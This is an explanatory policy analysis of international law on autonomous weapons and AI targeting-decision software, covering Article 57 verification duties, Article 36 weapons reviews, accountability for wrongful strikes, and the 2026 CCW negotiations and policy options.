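The Pentagon's directive governs only American forces. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies much more widely. It requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol, but *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) notes that the duty is also part of customary law, which binds states outside the treaty.

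### How far may an attacker rely on an estimate?

Article 57 does not refer to machines or percentages. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it said that "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. On that reading, an officer may rely on a program, just as on a scout or a radar, if doing so is reasonable and no better check is practically possible.

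Suppose an estimate of 0.87 that the truck beside the barn is a launcher is well calibrated, and a drone could take another look within ten minutes. Assume, for illustration, that the drone would correctly identify 95% of launchers and mistake 10% of pipe loads for launchers. If it identified a launcher, the probability would rise to about 98%. If it identified pipe, which has a 16% chance, the probability would fall to about 27%. An officer who attacks a parked truck at 0.87 while the drone is free has not done everything feasible. If the truck seems about to fire rockets at a town and no drone is near, the same estimate may be enough.

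Under the protocol, a person also counts as a civilian in case of doubt. Taken literally, this rule would forbid almost every attack, since even an estimate of 0.99 leaves some doubt. Britain said on ratification that the presumption applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment of the information reasonably available. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked in 2003 whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, in the circumstances, that the person was a combatant. Neither test sets a percentage, and both depend on how the attacker arrived at the belief. A score of 0.99 from a program that nobody has tested on the local population could therefore be a worse basis for an attack than a score of 0.9 from a well-tested program.

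Sari divides verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, judging the target's legal status, and identifying the particular person or object. A score alone hides the first two, because it does not show how old or reliable the underlying evidence is.

Good software can also improve compliance with the law by finding evidence that analysts would have missed. If an army has such software and can use it in time, the duty to do everything feasible may require the army to use it. This argument is persuasive for software used to find reasons not to attack, but weaker for software that mainly produces more targets, because each new target also needs checking. Dorsey and Bo warn that cognitive bias, system errors and speed can distort human oversight.

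### Why the answer differs for a weapon

An officer who receives a recommendation to strike a truck knows which truck it is before approving the strike. With enough time and information, the officer can complete all four parts of Sari's duty. Someone who launches a drone to search a valley for rocket launchers does not yet know which vehicle it will hit.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, holds that people must complete the verification before they launch such a weapon. Sari argues that they cannot, because the duty concerns the actual person or object under attack. It therefore continues until the target is identified, and by then only the weapon may be able to identify it. The rule against disproportionate attacks raises the same difficulty. Nobody can weigh the civilian harm from hitting a particular vehicle against its military value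 without knowing which vehicle it is or who is beside it.

Sari's reading fits the treaty's wording better, since it refers to "the objectives to be attacked". But it could leave a machine doing part of the verification with no person able to correct it. To address this, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes restricting such weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren by the afternoon, whereas a tank remains a military object. Under this restriction, a judgment made before launch is much more likely to hold when the weapon strikes, although a crowd could still gather around the tank.

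According to Blanchard and Bruun, the legal concern with autonomous weapons is whether users can foresee and control the effects, while the concern with decision support is automation bias in users' legal judgments.

### Does targeting software need a weapons review?

Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not prescribe any tests or require the state to publish the result. An autonomous drone clearly needs such a review, but lawyers disagree about whether a program that only recommends targets does.

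The argument against a review is that the program applies no force. Sari treats autonomous weapons as weapons in the legal sense because they engage targets directly, whereas support systems only inform a decision. If informing an attack made something a means of warfare, maps and weather forecasts would need reviews too. A reviewer would also struggle to find a list of trucks unlawful, since the list harms nobody until someone acts on it.

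The argument for a review is that "means or method" must cover more than weapons, because otherwise the treaty would not need the words. An army that bombs the homes of people whose scores pass a threshold, after a 20-second check, has adopted a new way of fighting, regardless of what it calls the software. The review is meant to find legal problems before anyone is hurt, and a program that nominates thousands of targets can cause as much harm as a faulty missile.

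The word "method" gives the stronger case for review, because it covers the whole procedure, including the threshold, the evidence on the screen and the time each officer has. A review of the code alone would miss most of what the officers said went wrong with Lavender. The word "method" would also exclude maps and weather forecasts, unless an army used them to choose targets. The American political declaration on military AI, launched in 2023, largely avoids the dispute. It counts decision support as a military AI capability and recommends steps such as legal reviews for all such capabilities, but it is not binding.

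A review of the whole procedure would require much more testing. To be 95% confident that a program wrongly flags fewer than one harmless object in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 harmless examples without an error, since 0.999^2,995 is about 0.05. A computer can process them overnight, but if the test includes an officer who spends three minutes on each example, it takes about 150 hours. A substantial update to the model could mean repeating the test. Governments have not agreed on when an update requires a new review. In September 2026, according to the United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France and the United States each listed reviews of modified systems among the matters that still needed work.

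### Who is responsible when an approved target was wrong?

Suppose an officer approves the strike on the truck, the missile kills the driver, and the cargo turns out to be irrigation pipe. If the officer honestly and reasonably believed the truck carried a launcher, approving the strike was probably not a war crime. If the officer approved it without checking, whether it was a war crime may depend on the court. The Yugoslavia tribunal held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly but not negligently. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, which are harder to prove against someone who simply trusted what the screen showed.

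The commander may have had more influence on the outcome by choosing the threshold and allowing one minute per target. Article 57 covers those who plan attacks as well as those who approve them. Commanders are also responsible for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. But if the officer committed no crime, that rule does not apply, and prosecutors would have to base a case on the commander's own choices. A measured error rate could help them, because a commander who has read that 10% of the names on a list are wrong can hardly claim to have been unaware of the risk.

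The developer may have caused the error by training the model on too few pictures of farm trucks. But an engineer who finished work on the model two years before the attack did not plan or decide on it in any ordinary sense. Criminal liability would normally require proof that the engineer knowingly helped someone commit a crime, and careless labelling falls far short of that.

The state is the easiest to hold responsible in principle, because the protocol makes it answerable for everything its armed forces do. The driver's family would have to show that the attack broke the law, but not which officer was guilty. Their claim could still fail if the staff had done everything feasible and made a reasonable mistake. The state holds any records that would settle this, and it has a stake in the outcome.

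### The definition and rules agreed in Geneva

Governments negotiate about autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty has 128 member states and separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, an expert group met for a total of 30 days under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch to draft elements of a possible agreement. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

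The group's December 2025 draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks. A system can still meet this definition if a person sets the target's parameters in advance. Because the definition covers combinations, software at a headquarters could be part of an autonomous weapon if it chose vehicles and sent drones to attack them without anyone's approval.

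Because the definition uses "and", a system falls outside it if a person performs even one of the three tasks. Critics therefore worry that a system could be excluded because a human rubber-stamps its choices. Sari explains that some governments wanted "and/or" to avoid loopholes, while others feared that a broad definition would restrict weapons that armed forces already use lawfully. Sari would drop "identify" and interpret "select" broadly, so that the definition depends on how people and the system actually divide the work.

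Before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch recorded how the group understood the final wording. According to a United Nations transcript, whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon sent against a "specific group of targets" is outside the definition if the people planning or carrying out the attack have "themselves determined" the group, for example by identifying a particular formation. If people name only a class of targets and the system finds its members, the weapon is covered. This closely resembles the Pentagon's distinction, but "themselves determined" may require more than a single click to approve a list of 50 vehicles that software drew up. A government that wanted to keep such an attack outside the definition would say that approving the list was enough.

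The rules take a two-part approach, banning some autonomous weapons and limiting the rest. The July draft, as the ICRC describes it, banned the use of any autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires. For other autonomous weapons, it required human judgment and control, realistic testing, and adequate predictability and reliability. The ICRC supported that text but wanted to add the restriction to objects that are military by nature and a ban on weapons that target people. It doubts that a machine can reliably recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering.

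The final report was weaker. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, one day before adoption. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice. Turkey joined the consensus only on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and did not require constant direct human control.

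### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's members had to decide in November whether to turn these elements into a treaty. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution calling on the CCW to begin negotiating an instrument (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, to produce a draft protocol by 2028.

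Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), published in a newsletter sympathetic to a treaty, describes how the wording changed on the conference's last night. Supporters of a treaty first gave up a firm promise of a protocol. At around 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

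The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. Governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

The change of verb probably matters less than campaigners suggest, since Russia or the United States could have blocked a finished treaty in 2028 under either wording. Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" is more serious, because the group no longer has an agreed aim of banning anything. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to go elsewhere. Governments negotiated treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008 outside the CCW, but the United States, Russia and China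 have joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main producers would do little to restrain their drones directly. South Africa and India warned in September against moving the issue to other forums.

### The General Assembly and military AI

Decision support mostly falls outside the Geneva talks because a person approves the attack. The General Assembly addresses it in a separate process on AI in the military domain. In Resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, the Assembly asked for governments' views, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. It continued the process a year later with Resolution 80/58, and governments held informal exchanges in June 2026.

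The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single country can stop it from discussing targeting software. But its resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does, and states do not negotiate rules in informal exchanges. Military AI is also a broad subject that includes supply planning and aircraft maintenance as well as lists of people to bomb, so targeting software gets only part of the attention.

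### What governments and campaigners want

Human Rights Watch and Article 36, a British campaign group named after the weapons-review clause, both want a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control. Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The phrase could equally apply to an officer approving a machine's list of targets, and Human Rights Watch has also raised concerns about AI that helps choose targets. The ICRC says that people must never hand legal assessments to a machine. That position would rule out using a score alone to decide whether someone is a fighter, even if a person later clicked to approve the strike.

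Russia argues that existing law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It also told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. The United States prefers voluntary measures, but it proposed more detailed work than Russia did. Its proposals included legal and technical subgroups, as well as exchanges in which states would describe how they apply the law. These exchanges could be useful if governments disclosed test results or how often officers reject recommendations, which they have rarely done.

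China's position is less clear. It says it supports developing rules within the CCW, and it was not among the five countries that voted against the October resolution. In 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. One feature it listed was that nobody could stop them once they had started. If a weapon must have that feature to count as unacceptable, a stop button would exempt it from the ban, even if the operator had only two seconds to press it.

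Britain wants the work to stay in the CCW and asked in September for a mandate with broad support, without calling for a treaty. In 2025 the government announced a "digital targeting web", costing more than £1 billion, to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces by 2027. In the government's example, a sensor on a ship or in space finds a threat and a jet, a drone or a cyberattack disables it. If a person approves each target, the web is decision support, which the Geneva definition leaves out, so the Geneva rules would not apply to it. Britain is bound by Article 36, but it is unsettled whether the web's targeting software is a "means or method of warfare" that Britain must review.

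### Three options for decision support

Blanchard and Bruun write that governments could add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a new process for it, or make no special arrangement.

Negotiating on autonomous weapons and decision-support software together would let diplomats apply years of work on human control to the officer who approves a list of targets. It would also make it harder for an army to avoid the rules by having a person click to approve. But delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) spent a whole night arguing over one verb, and the states that resisted rules for weapons would be able to block rules for software too. Adding software to the talks now could delay rules for both.

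A new process could focus on questions that the weapons talks barely address, such as how long a reviewer needs and what evidence the screen should show. The Assembly's exchanges could develop into such a process, but it would need diplomats, money and probably several years. With two processes, each might also leave the hardest cases to the other, such as a server that picks targets for drones it does not control.

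Making no special arrangement would be the quickest choice, and targeting software would still be subject to law because Article 57 already applies to every attack. But each government would decide for itself, usually in secret, how much doubt is acceptable and whether its software needs a review.

Blanchard and Bruun think the similarities and differences between the two technologies could justify any of these options, and that the choice will depend on political will. They recommend that states consider whether decision support needs its own process, draw on the work on autonomous weapons, and fund research on what that work has missed. After November, a separate process looks more promising than a joint one. Governments could act sooner on weapons reviews, since any state can decide on its own to review its targeting software under Article 36 and publish its method.
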